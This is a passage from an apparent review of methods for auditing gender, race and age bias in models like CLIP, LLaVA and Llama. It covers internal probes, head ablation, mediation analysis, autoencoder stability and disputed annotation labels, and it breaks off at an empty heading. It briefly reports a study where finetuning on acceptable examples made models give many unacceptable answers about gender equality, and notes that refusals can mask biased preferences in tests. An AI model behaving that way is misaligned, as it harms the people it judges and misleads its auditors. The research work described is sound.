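$$\text{bias}(e)=\frac{n_F-n_M}{n_F+n_M+n_N}$$

where the three counts are the female, male and neutral texts. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.90 for electricians, which means 54 more male texts than female ones. Bouchouchi and colleagues then trained the model on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias, and the score moved to −0.17, or about ten more male texts than female ones.

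They summarise a whole set of professions with a polarisation score:

$$\text{polarisation}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\frac{|\text{bias}(e)-\mu|}{1+|\mu|}$$

Here ℰ is the set of professions and μ is the average bias across it. Because the score subtracts this average, it measures differences between professions. A model that called everyone "he" would have a bias of −1 for every profession and a polarisation of zero. The score could therefore miss most of a male default like the one in the ambiguous pictures.

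To measure the encoded bias, they take the model's vector for the last token of the same prompt and calculate how far it points along a gender direction built from pairs such as "woman" and "man". They then compare how widely the professions spread along that direction with how widely they spread along 200 random directions. After the bias training, the spread along the gender direction was smaller but still above the random range. The order of the professions inside the trained model still matched the bias that the original model had expressed.

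Two further results suggest that the remaining associations matter. When the researchers asked the trained model to describe people in the style of the 1950s, reflecting the gender roles of the time, its polarisation for professions rose to 0.39, close to the original model's 0.44. Removing the gender direction from every layer lowered it to 0.11. The same removal lowered the original model's polarisation to 0.08.

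The 1950s prompt is weak evidence of hidden bias because it asks for stereotypes. A model that treated everyone fairly but knew some history could give the same answers. Ordinary tasks provide better evidence. Bias training reduced Llama's polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08 in reading exercises for people learning English, but didn't reduce it in bedtime stories. A tester could have found this with an output test alone, but only if they had thought to ask for stories. The internal measure had already shown that the associations were still there.

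Refusals can also hide preferences. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silenced Biases* that fairness tests often wrongly count refusals as evidence of fairness.

### When the inside changes what a test means

Training doesn't always leave encoded bias unchanged. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared base and aligned versions of Llama 3, again using only text. When they asked the 70-billion-parameter models directly whether "black" goes with things such as guilt and weapons, biased answers fell from 49.6% in the base version to 8.1% in the aligned one. When they asked the models to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

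These output tests show that alignment improved one result and worsened the other. To find out why, Sun and colleagues took the smaller 8-billion-parameter models and copied the activity for "black" and "white" from the pairing task into a prompt asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The base model showed little preference, while the aligned one favoured colour. Sun and colleagues infer that the aligned model doesn't represent the task as being about race, so its safeguards aren't triggered. When they replaced the activity with activity from a prompt clearly about race, biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

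Another possible reading is that the aligned model treats "black" as a colour, so pairing it with guilt may reflect colour symbolism more than beliefs about Black people. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the biased share was 38.5%, below the 50% expected from random pairing. On this reading, the pairing task is a poor measure of racial bias in the aligned model, and the 91.4% is not good evidence of such bias. Both readings rely on evidence from inside the model, so this evidence can help an auditor judge whether an output test is valid, even when it reveals no new bias.

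### Reusing a model's embeddings

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that an association may do harm even if the model never expresses it, because companies increasingly use embeddings from vision-language models in other systems, such as image search and automated screening. Suppose a picture library uses these embeddings to rank its photographs, and someone searches for "women at work". If the embeddings associate floristry with women and flying with men, a florist with a hidden face may rank high and a pilot in a helmet low. Training the model to write "a person" may not change the ranking, because the search doesn't use the model's descriptions.

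Developers already reuse models this way. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) describes a search model built on a generative one. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) does something similar with two Qwen3.5 models, removing the part that produces words and using the last token's vector as the embedding.

The best evidence that encoded associations carry over into search comes from Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*. They studied two versions of CLIP and one of BLIP-2, using portraits of people who had identified their own race and gender. For each portrait *w*, they compared its similarity to 25 pleasant words (*A*) and 25 unpleasant ones (*B*):

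$$\text{association}(w)=\frac{\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\text{std}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

A portrait with an average similarity of 0.22 to the pleasant words and 0.20 to the unpleasant ones, and a standard deviation of 0.02, would score 1. The researchers then used each portrait to retrieve 500 words from a list of about 20,000 and measured how pleasant those words were. Portraits with more negative associations tended to retrieve more unpleasant words. Across 114 such comparisons, including searches for pictures with text, the rank correlation averaged 0.83. The average was about the same, 0.82, for the 72 comparisons that test bias; the other 42 are baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words.

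A high correlation is unsurprising because both measures use the same cosine similarities. Ghate and colleagues respond that the correlation still varied between groups. In BLIP-2, it fell to about 0.5 when they searched for pictures using phrases for Asian men and Black men. The study is good evidence that plain retrieval doesn't correct an association in the embeddings, but weaker evidence for examining a model's internals, since CLIP's embedding is already its output and a tester can check the search results directly.

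The evidence is thinner for generative models. Marin-Llobet and colleagues matched their ambiguous pictures with the most similar ones in a small collection of pictures of visible men and women. Women made up 70% to 80% of the matches for florists and preschool teachers, but almost none of the matches for construction workers. The matches followed the model's internal leaning rather than its male guesses. But the women in the collection appeared indoors in service jobs and the men outdoors in physical ones, so the florist pictures may have been matched by setting rather than gender. The researchers call the result preliminary and draw no conclusion about real systems.

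The female leaning also fades in the later layers. The internal score comes from picture patches in the middle layers, while Ovis-Embedding uses the last token of the sequence, which may or may not have picked up the female association from those patches before it faded. Training a model to produce search embeddings can also change what it encodes. Because the search model reuses the chat model, a female leaning inside the chat model is a good reason to suspect a problem in the search model's embeddings and test them, but it can't replace that test.

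### New prompts and further training

An encoded association may also matter if someone changes the prompt. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested text-only models on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations, and measured how much the model's choice depended on the pronoun's gender. For Llama 3 70B, the average difference fell from 22% to 10% when they replaced plain text completion with a multiple-choice question. But the pattern across occupations hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.94 for every model tested. These results show that bias can survive a new prompt, but they come from the models' word choices and probabilities, so they don't show that an auditor needs to examine the inner layers to find it.

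Internal audits may be more useful for fixing bias than for finding it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions to avoid bias worked in simple hiring tests but failed when the tests included realistic details about the job. The models then favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. An output test was enough to reveal this bias, but the fix required access to the models' activations. Neutralising the race and gender directions there kept the bias below 2.5% in every scenario, and usually below 1%.

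Further training can produce behaviour that earlier tests seemed to rule out. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained language models on examples that were all acceptable in their own context. The rate of unacceptable answers about gender equality then rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. The researchers attribute this to the models applying behaviour from one context in another where it is wrong. The experiment shows that a good score may not last after a customer adapts the model, but it doesn't show that the bias was already present inside the model.

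Older work on image models gives more direct evidence that models inherit bias from pretraining. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases from pretraining often remained after further training, even when the new data didn't contain them. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found inherited biases, but fairly small changes to the new training data corrected them, often with little loss of accuracy. An auditor who finds an association inside a model therefore has reason to test again after each round of training, but can't predict from it what the retrained model will do.

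## Does a named feature cause the biased output?

A feature can match a demographic label closely and still have no influence on the model's answers. For example, CLIP might represent whether a doctor looks like a woman without using that information to sort photographs by profession.

Ablation can test whether a feature contributes to the biased output, provided the auditor compares the effect of removing it with the effect of removing random features. The results for DeBiasLens's gender units showed why this comparison is needed. The auditor should also measure accuracy, because a model that can no longer recognise doctors will treat male and female doctors equally. If removing the feature doesn't change the bias, the result is hard to interpret, because other parts of the network may carry the same information.

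### Choosing four heads out of 384

Yasser and colleagues ran this test on a version of CLIP whose image encoder has 24 layers of 16 attention heads. CLIP's vector for an image *I* is a sum, so they could separate out what each head adds to it:

$$M(I)=\sum_{l=0}^{23}\sum_{h=0}^{15}c_{l,h}(I)+\text{other terms}$$

They used 42 of FACET's 52 categories. For each profession *p*, they averaged a head's contribution over all the photographs of that profession, which gives a vector *v*. They then compared *v* with text embeddings for the profession (*t<sub>p</sub>*) and for each demographic group (*t<sub>d</sub>*):

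$$S_{\text{occ}}=\cos(v,t_p),\qquad S_d=\cos(v,t_d)$$

A head became a candidate if it passed two thresholds for at least one profession. Its similarity to the profession had to be large enough in absolute value, and its strongest demographic similarity had to exceed the second strongest by a minimum gap. For example, a head with similarities of 0.12 to "female" and 0.05 to "male" has a gap of 0.07. The gap rule excludes heads that respond about equally to every demographic phrase.

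To set the thresholds, Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 pairs of values. For each pair, they replaced the contribution of every head that passed with its mean over all the photographs, so the head no longer distinguished one picture from another. They kept the pair that gave the lowest Cramér's V without reducing accuracy. For gender, four heads passed, all in the last three layers. As a control, they averaged out four random heads from the same layers in the same way, and repeated this ten times with different heads.

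| Heads averaged out | Accuracy | V for gender | V for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 0.381 | 0.224 |
| Four named for gender | 64.72% | 0.362 | – |
| Four random heads (mean of ten draws) | 64.16% | 0.381 | – |
| Three named for age | 64.50% | 0.366 | 0.222 |
| Three random heads (mean of ten draws) | 63.87% | – | 0.226 |

The overall V of 0.381 probably includes more than bias. It can't be an average over professions, because the five professions with the strongest gender bias average only 0.336. It may come from one large table of gender against predicted profession. If so, even a perfect classifier would score above zero, because the professions have different shares of men and women. FACET's craftsmen, for instance, include 598 men and 158 women.

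The results for single professions are easier to interpret. Most of the change for doctors came from one head in the last layer, L23H4 (layer 23, head 4):

| Heads averaged out | Male doctors called doctors | Male doctors called nurses | Female doctors called doctors | Female doctors called nurses | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 39.4% | 13.4% | 78.2% | 0.399 |
| L23H4 only | 38.3% | 37.8% | 26.3% | 60.9% | 0.237 |
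| All four | 38.3% | 36.7% | 29.6% | 55.3% | 0.212 |

With all four heads averaged out, CLIP recognised 53 of the 179 female doctors, up from 24, but still labelled more than half of the women as nurses. The share of female craftsmen it labelled as sellers fell from 38.6% to 31.0%, while the share of male craftsmen rose slightly from 14.2% to 15.2%. L23H4 again accounted for about 90% of the fall in V.

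### How strong is the evidence?

The random control shows that most heads in these layers have little effect on gender bias. It is weaker evidence that the text comparison identified the heads that do. The threshold search selected for lower V, so it would have favoured almost any set containing L23H4, even if the similarity scores had been meaningless. The random heads were not selected this way. A fairer control would shuffle the scores among the heads, rerun the full search, and see how often the result was as good. The search also rejected any thresholds that reduced accuracy, so the lack of a drop in accuracy is unsurprising.

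Yasser and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and offer some independent evidence. They used TextSpan, which picks the phrases from a dictionary that best explain how a head's contribution varies between images. The dictionary had 3,497 general descriptions, 42 occupations and six demographic groups, and the phrases picked for L23H4 included "A photo of a woman". This supports the name because TextSpan doesn't use V. But TextSpan relies on CLIP's text embeddings, which may mix gender with clothes or occupations.

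The method worked much less well for age. CLIP recognised 89.3% of the young guards and 44.8% of the older ones, and averaging out the three age heads left both figures almost unchanged. V for guards rose slightly, from 0.238 to 0.247. With only 29 older guards, each photograph accounts for 3.4 percentage points, so small changes mean little. Yasser and colleagues suggest that CLIP may spread age information over many heads, but they accept that their ranking may be poor at finding it.

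L23H4 was both one of the three age heads and one of the four gender heads. Averaging out the age heads lowered V by 0.015 for gender but only 0.002 for age, so the heads named for age had a larger effect on V for gender.

The ablation also moved some of the bias elsewhere. Of the 19 professions with significant gender bias, accuracy rose in 11 and fell in seven. It rose by 7.6 points for doctors but fell by 5.4 for nurses, because CLIP now misclassified more nurses as doctors. Yasser and colleagues therefore present ablation as a way to diagnose bias, not to remove it. The V scores for gender also exclude the 55 people labelled non-binary, even though "non-binary" phrases helped to choose the heads, so the ablation could have made CLIP worse for them without affecting those scores.

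### Which results need FACET's labels?

An auditor who rejects FACET's gender labels can still accept part of this audit:

| Finding | Labels of people that it needs |
|---|---|
| Averaging out the heads changes CLIP's predictions | None |
| "A photo of a woman" helps to explain L23H4's activity | None |
| Accuracy rises by 0.42 points | Occupation |
| These four heads are the ones to test | Occupation, and gender through the threshold search |
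| CLIP recognises more of the female doctors | Occupation and gender |

Even the last finding can survive some errors in the labels. If the errors are random, they shrink the measured gap between men and women by the same factor before and after the ablation, so the factor cancels:

$$\frac{\text{measured gap after}}{\text{measured gap before}}=\frac{(a-b)\,\Delta_{\text{after}}}{(a-b)\,\Delta_{\text{before}}}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{after}}}{\Delta_{\text{before}}}$$

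The gap between the rates at which CLIP misidentified female and male doctors as nurses fell from 38.8 percentage points to 18.6, or by about half. If 10% of the gender labels in each group were wrong at random, the true gaps would be 48.5 and 23.3 points, so the fall would still be about half.

Errors that follow a visible cue don't cancel in this way. If L23H4 and the annotators both relied on hair length, an improvement for long-haired men could appear in the table as an improvement for women.

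### Replacing a whole layer's activity

Zhao and colleagues tested models that answer in words, including LLaVA and InstructBLIP, and changed whole layers instead of single heads. They asked a model whether a photograph showed, for example, a male nurse, then replaced "male" with "female" and asked again. The change in the model's score for "yes" is the total effect.

To find out how much of that effect passes through a particular layer, they asked the question with the wrong gender again, but shifted the layer's activity 40% of the way towards its activity for the right gender. Let *Y*(1, *M*(1)) be the score for the wrong gender, *Y*(0, *M*(0)) the score for the right one, and *Y*(1, *M*(0)) the score for the wrong gender with the altered layer. Then, averaged over the photographs,

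$$\text{total}=Y(1,M(1))-Y(0,M(0)),\qquad \text{indirect}=Y(1,M(1))-Y(1,M(0))$$

and the direct effect is the total minus the indirect effect. Suppose the score is 1.0 for the right gender, 0.4 for the wrong one, and 0.7 for the wrong one with the altered layer. The total effect is −0.6 and the indirect effect is −0.3, so the layer's share is 50%. Shares can exceed 100%. If the altered layer had raised the score to 1.1, the indirect effect would be −0.7 and the direct effect +0.1.

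In the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, the share on FACET rose from 33% in the first language layer to 65% in the last, and was about 35% in the vision layers. The vision shares may be an artefact of the procedure, because LLaVA's vision encoder processes only the picture, which was the same for both questions, so replacing its activity should have changed nothing.

The total effect is also a doubtful measure of bias. A model that recognised gender presentation perfectly would answer "yes" to the right question and "no" to the wrong one, and so have a very large total effect. The method may therefore locate the layers that help a model answer correctly as well as those that produce stereotypes.

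The results depended on the wording of the question. When the question to InstructBLIP named an occupation, the indirect effect was −0.274 for the last language layer and −0.026 for the last vision layer. When the question left out the occupation and asked about skin, hair colour and hair type, the vision layers had effects of about −0.27, stronger than those of any language layer. An auditor who used only one kind of question could easily attribute the bias to the wrong part of the model.

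Zhao and colleagues also checked whether their scores could guide a repair. They weakened six layers of LLaVA one at a time by shrinking some of their weights, and recorded the change in a bias score that started at 0.326:

| Layer | Indirect effect | Weights cut by 50% | Cut by 30% | Cut by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language layer | −0.0384 | +0.049 | +0.043 | +0.052 |
| Middle language layer | −0.0685 | +0.010 | +0.003 | +0.001 |
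| Last language layer | −0.0755 | +0.153 | +0.182 | +0.189 |
| First vision layer | −0.0390 | +0.176 | +0.183 | +0.194 |
| Middle vision layer | −0.0404 | +0.158 | +0.160 | +0.161 |
| Last vision layer | −0.0400 | +0.161 | +0.161 | +0.161 |

The middle language layer had the second-largest indirect effect, but weakening it barely changed the bias score. Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.33 between the indirect effects and the changes in bias score at 30%, but their printed values give about 0.18. Because the indirect effects are negative, a positive correlation means that layers with stronger indirect effects changed the bias score slightly less. With only six layers, neither correlation can be distinguished from zero.

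It isn't clear that these changes reduced bias. The paper defines the score as the average probability of "yes" to the question with the wrong gender, but it counts a rise as an improvement. It also warns that a damaged vision encoder might inflate the score by making the model answer "no" by default, though more "no" answers would lower the score as defined. Either way, the model may have lost some of its ability to process the image, and the experiment included no accuracy test that could reveal this.

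Cutting the last vision layer's weights by 10% or by 50% gave exactly the same result, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the intervention never reached that layer. But in that case the score should have stayed at 0.326, and it rose by 0.161. A mismatch between the baseline and the later measurements would explain the rise, and it could also account for most of the apparent effect in the other vision layers.

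### Do internal scores predict biased behaviour?

An ablation changes one feature inside one model. Older research instead compares many models, or many versions of one model, to see whether those with more internal bias also produce more biased output.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias measured inside word embeddings, which give each word a single vector, predicts bias in programs built on them. They measured internal bias with WEAT, which tests, for example, whether male words lie closer to words about careers and female words closer to words about family. They made embeddings more or less biased by removing some sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They then used each version to build programs that worked out whom a pronoun referred to or detected hate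 speech, and compared the programs' errors across groups.

Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, the researchers found no correlation between the internal score and measures of bias that held reliably. The best case was a moderate positive correlation on the pronoun task with one type of embedding. In English hate speech detection, the score's correlation with one measure of bias was positive when the researchers had moved the vectors and negative when they had changed the training text. They advise developers to test the application itself.

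Later work suggests that some of these weak correlations arose because internal bias and biased behaviour were measured on different words or datasets. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using words taken from the downstream tests. The correlation became moderate to high for the pronoun task but stayed low or absent for hate speech. Even on the pronoun task, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero had an F1 gap of about 0.1. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an internal measure correlated strongly with biased behaviour when both were measured on the same dataset, but not when the internal measure was taken on a different one (*r*² = 0.025).

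In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) compared bias in vision-language models before and after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. To measure bias before fine-tuning, they hid the gendered words in captions and had the model fill them in. They also gave each model an extra round of training on gender-neutral captions, such as "A person walking their dog" in place of "A woman walking her dog". The extra training usually reduced the bias measured before fine-tuning but had no consistent effect on bias in the fine-tuned question-answering models. It narrowed accuracy gaps between groups on one question-answering test and, for most models, on image search.

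Their "intrinsic" measure uses the words the model predicts, not its internal activity. It also depends on gender labels taken from captions. The researchers note that these labels matched another team's human labels on only 66.3% of the images, although some mismatches may involve people whose captions mention no gender.

Ghate and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.83 between CLIP-style embeddings and search results, think fine-tuning explains why internal scores predict some kinds of behaviour and not others. Fine-tuning can teach a model new associations, while plain search uses the embeddings unchanged. This explanation is plausible, and it gives an auditor of a fine-tuned model little reason to rely on scores from before the fine-tuning.

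*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) studied 131 CLIP models and often found correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 between a model's internal bias and how well it did on later tasks. This suggests that better models often contain stronger associations, not that those associations made their results more biased.

A model with a weaker internal signal for race can behave in a more biased way. When Sun and colleagues had language models describe their own internal activity for "black" and "white" in the word-pairing task, the average number of race-related descriptions was 96 for the base model and 25 for the aligned one, yet the aligned model made more biased pairings. An auditor who treated a weak race feature as a sign of fairness would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision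 Leakage* (2026) likewise reports that association scores do not reliably predict biased decisions in language models.

### Would another autoencoder find the same feature?

Every copy of the same version of CLIP contains L23H4. The units in a sparse autoencoder are created by training, which starts from random numbers, so they can differ from one run to the next. If a "female" unit appears in one run but not in the next, ablating it gives evidence about how a single run divided up CLIP's activity.

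In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model with the same data, changing only the random starting point. Because the order of the units is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that pairs each unit in one autoencoder with a unit in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a pair as the same feature if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both produced that pair, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two autoencoders trained on a small model, Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features, and two larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

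A feature with a sensible name in one autoencoder did not necessarily appear in the other. One unit responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the other autoencoder had no similar unit. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of units active, as in DeBiasLens, were less stable than the older kind that uses a sparsity penalty.

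Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, though this isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because the language model and autoencoders were different and the matching rule used only the decoder. Many features returned in nearly every run, and a smaller group returned in almost none. Removing these unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions only slightly, and much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

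The unstable features also tended to cover the same region of the model's activation space in every run, but each autoencoder divided that region differently. Something similar could happen with gender. Suppose CLIP has separate directions for long hair, make-up and dresses, all at right angles. One autoencoder might learn a unit for each, while another learns a unit that combines them:

$$u=\frac{\text{hair}+\text{make-up}+\text{dress}}{\sqrt3}$$

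The combined unit's cosine with each of the three separate units is 1/√3, or 0.58, so none would count as a match. An auditor would probably name the combined unit "female" and the separate units after what they respond to. Both autoencoders would have captured part of the same information, and removing all three directions would have the same effect on CLIP in either case.

An autoencoder can perform well even if its features aren't reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on smaller amounts of language-model activity with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activity nearly as well, and its best single unit for a concept predicted that concept about as accurately. But only 2% of its features closely matched those of the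 500-million-token autoencoder, compared with 29% when the training data was increased to 50 million tokens. An auditor could therefore find a unit that predicts "female" well in every run, but a different unit each time. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility whenever a study draws conclusions about single features.

There is less evidence for models that process images, and some of it needs careful interpretation. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained autoencoders for the vision-language model PaliGemma 2 and found an average similarity of 0.93 between matching units. But more than 99% of the units had the same position number as their best match in the other run. This would almost never happen with independent runs, so the two runs probably began from the same set of features. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability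 of another type of autoencoder to a shared starting point, and proposes a change to training that made features in a language model more repeatable. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that a different method of finding concepts gave more consistent results on CLIP.

The most important question for a bias audit is whether removing the matching feature has the same effect in each run. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this directly and suggests reporting both how many matched pairs pass and how many look similar. In DINOv2, a model trained only on images, a larger share of pairs passed in layer 11 than in layer 6.

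### Autoencoders and simple classifiers

An auditor doesn't need an autoencoder just to find out whether CLIP encodes gender. Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *SEM*, trained linear classifiers to predict profession, gender and race from CLIP's embeddings and from an autoencoder's units. Predictions from both were nearly perfect.

The autoencoder did make it easier to separate profession from demographics. Guimard and colleagues trained a classifier for profession on balanced data, then tried to predict gender or race from nothing but its scores for each profession. Their measure is

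$$D=1-\frac{\text{accuracy from profession scores}-\text{chance}}{\text{accuracy from all features}-\text{chance}}$$

If gender can be predicted with 98% accuracy from all the features and 90% from the profession scores, and chance is 50%, then *D* is 1 − 40/48, or 0.17. *D* would be 1 if the profession scores contained no information about gender. With CLIP's original embeddings, it was as low as 0.05 to 0.15. Using the autoencoder's units multiplied it by 1.7 to 2.6 for gender and 5.6 to 5.7 for race.

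This is a reason to use an autoencoder to remove gender information while keeping information about professions. It doesn't show that any single unit is named correctly, because the classifiers combine many units and learn from the group labels they are given.

### When the name is wrong but the effect is real

Two auditors may disagree about whether the attention head L23H4 responds to gender or to long hair. They can still agree that replacing the head's output with its average makes CLIP recognise about twice as many of the doctors whom FACET's annotators saw as women. If most of those doctors have long hair, both interpretations fit this result.

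An ablation can provide evidence against a name if its effect differs from what the name predicts. L23H4 isn't just a "nurse" head, for example, because replacing its output with an average also changed how often CLIP mistook female craftsmen for sellers. "Age" is a poor name for the group of three heads that barely affected age bias. But ablation can't distinguish "female" from "long hair" if the two occur together in nearly all the photographs. Distinguishing them requires pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men, and somebody has to decide who belongs in each set.

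How much the name of head L23H4 matters depends on the claim. A developer who wants CLIP to stop mistaking these particular doctors for nurses can use the result without settling the name, but anyone claiming that the change helps women in general has to settle it first. Averaging out L23H4 alone led CLIP to recognise 23 more of the 179 female doctors. If 140 of the 179 had long hair and the head responded only to hair, all 23 would be among those 140, an improvement of 16 percentage points for that group, and the other 39 women would gain nothing.

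## What can an auditor do when the labels are disputed?

### Claiming less in the name

An auditor who can't tell whether a unit responds to women or to long hair can still describe it accurately. "Active on faces that FairFace's annotators called female" is clumsier than "female", but it stays true whatever anyone later decides about the labels. How much a name can claim depends on the test behind it:

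| What the auditor found | What the name can claim |
|---|---|
| The unit is active on 92% of faces labelled "female" and 30% of those labelled "male" | More active on faces that the annotators called female |
| The gap remains when the auditor compares only people with short hair | The same, and not just because of hair length |
| The unit's direction lies closest to the word "woman" | Closest, of the words tried, to CLIP's embedding of "woman" |
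| Switching the unit off changes which faces CLIP retrieves | Affects how CLIP ranks faces that the annotators called female |

Schumann and colleagues say that their labels for Open Images record gender presentation and age range as a third party judged them from visual cues, not anyone's self-identified gender or actual age.

Careful wording prevents an overclaim, but it doesn't improve the evidence. If the annotators judged gender by hair, a unit that responds to hair will still be named for "perceived gender". Readers may also drop the word "perceived", as auditors have done with FACET's gender labels.

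### Naming the features again with other labels

An auditor can record a model's activations once and repeat the naming step with every available set of labels, at little extra cost.

Here is an invented example. A collection of 1,000 photographs has three sets of labels for "aged 50 or over". Workers in country A supplied one set and workers in country B another, and the third uses the ages that the people pictured gave. Each set puts 500 people in the older group. The table shows how often three units are active in the older group, minus how often they are active in the younger one, in percentage points:

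| What the unit responds to | Country A's labels | Country B's labels | Stated ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey hair | 80 − 4 = 76 | 70 − 14 = 56 | 62 − 22 = 40 |
| Lined skin | 84 − 12 = 72 | 82 − 14 = 68 | 80 − 16 = 64 |
| Glasses | 36 − 24 = 12 | 32 − 28 = 4 | 28 − 32 = −4 |

If the auditor gives the name "older" to the unit with the largest gap, that is the grey-hair unit under country A's labels and the lined-skin unit under the other two sets. The auditor can report that both units are more active on older people under all three sets, by at least 40 points for the grey-hair unit and 64 for the lined-skin unit. The claim that the glasses unit tracks age doesn't hold under all three.

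Two of the three label sets favour the lined-skin unit, but deciding by majority vote would be a mistake because the sets measure different things. If the audit is about how recruiters in country A see applicants, country A's labels may be the right ones. Even if all the sets agreed, the name given to a unit could still be wrong, since different annotators can rely on the same cue.

An auditor needs to keep the photographs the same while changing the labels. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, introduced FHIBE, a benchmark that Sony AI built from photographs people submitted of themselves. In their tests, programs that detect people in pictures were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin on FACET.

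The two datasets' different skin tone labels are one possible explanation, but Xiang and colleagues found that body pose and hidden body parts affected accuracy. For one detector, they looked only at FHIBE pictures in which most of the body was visible, and found no significant difference by skin tone. This suggests that the photographs mattered, although any difference is harder to detect in a smaller set of pictures.

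### Keeping every annotator's answer

One dataset can supply several sets of labels if its builders keep each annotator's answers. Where several people annotated the same thing, FHIBE includes all their answers, with an anonymous identifier for each annotator and any demographic details that annotator chose to give.

An auditor could use individual annotators' answers to test how stable a unit's name is. A program would pick one annotator's answer at random for each face, then run the naming rule on the resulting labels. If it repeated this 1,000 times and named a unit "older" 950 times, the name would be fairly stable. If it chose "older" only 550 times, the name would depend heavily on which annotators the dataset's builders happened to ask.

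Some disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. In *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) showed annotators three faces at a time and asked which looked least like the other two. The researchers trained a model to learn how much weight each annotator gave to different aspects of a face. It predicted 61.7% of the answers about new faces, but only 52.8% when the researchers shuffled which annotator had given which answer. If the annotators had disagreed only out of carelessness, shuffling should have made little difference.

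A classifier given only the learned weights could also distinguish annotators by nationality or ancestry, scoring 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing. The annotators were judging similarity, so these scores don't measure how much nationality affects a label such as "female".

A few answers per face give only a rough idea of what people in general would say. If 60% of observers would call someone older, the share among three randomly chosen annotators has a standard error of

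$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{3}}=0.28$$

or 28 percentage points. With 25 annotators it is about 10 points. This matters less for an average over thousands of faces than for a small group or a single disputed picture.

How an auditor collects new answers also matters. Munir and colleagues describe a shift from asking people for labels to asking them to check a model's suggestions, and report that workers tend to confirm plausible ones. If CLIP supplied the suggestions, the new labels would partly repeat CLIP's own assumptions.

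### Dropping the subjective attributes

Some researchers avoid the dispute by leaving out attributes they consider too subjective. *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) used CelebA to test a CLIP-based method for evaluating image generators. Following an earlier study, it kept 28 of CelebA's 40 attributes and excluded the more subjective or ambiguous ones, such as "attractive" and "blurry".

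Their list still contains "male", "young", "chubby" and "big nose". It also keeps "bald" and "goatee", even though checkers rejected a large share of CelebA's positive labels for both. Selecting attributes by measured agreement would give a different list. For example, requiring 95% agreement between the two annotators who relabelled CelebA would exclude "young" and keep "male".

The excluded attributes include "big lips", "narrow eyes" and "pale skin". CelebA has no race labels, so these are among its few attributes that bear on racial stereotypes. Excluding them is reasonable for Lu and colleagues' purpose, but a bias audit that did the same would leave out attributes it ought to examine.

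In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) separate attributes that lie on a spectrum from those that don't, and report results for both groups. They trained image generators on CelebA and used a classifier to count how often each attribute appeared in real and generated pictures. The average difference between real and generated frequencies never fell below 3.25 percentage points for attributes on a spectrum, but fell as low as 0.71 for the others.

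They attribute this to where the classifier draws the line between having an attribute and lacking it. If every picture's score moves by a small amount δ, and *p*(*b*) is the density of pictures at the cut-off *b*, then

$$\text{change in the share counted}\approx p(b)\,\delta$$

With δ = 0.1, the share moves by 4 points when the density is 0.4 and by half a point when it is 0.05. Many people look neither clearly young nor clearly old, so a tiny change in a model could move many of them across the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues set their tiers partly by looking at the size of the shifts, which accounts for some of the difference between 3.25 and 0.71. The density explanation still holds, and it is a reason to report how many people lie near a cut-off.

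Tiers help readers decide how much to trust a result, and they work best when the auditor reports the lower tier instead of deleting it. An audit limited to attributes with high agreement would keep eyeglasses and perceived gender but would probably drop age, most skin-tone shades and several racial groups. It could then miss that a hiring tool rejected older applicants.

### Estimating the errors

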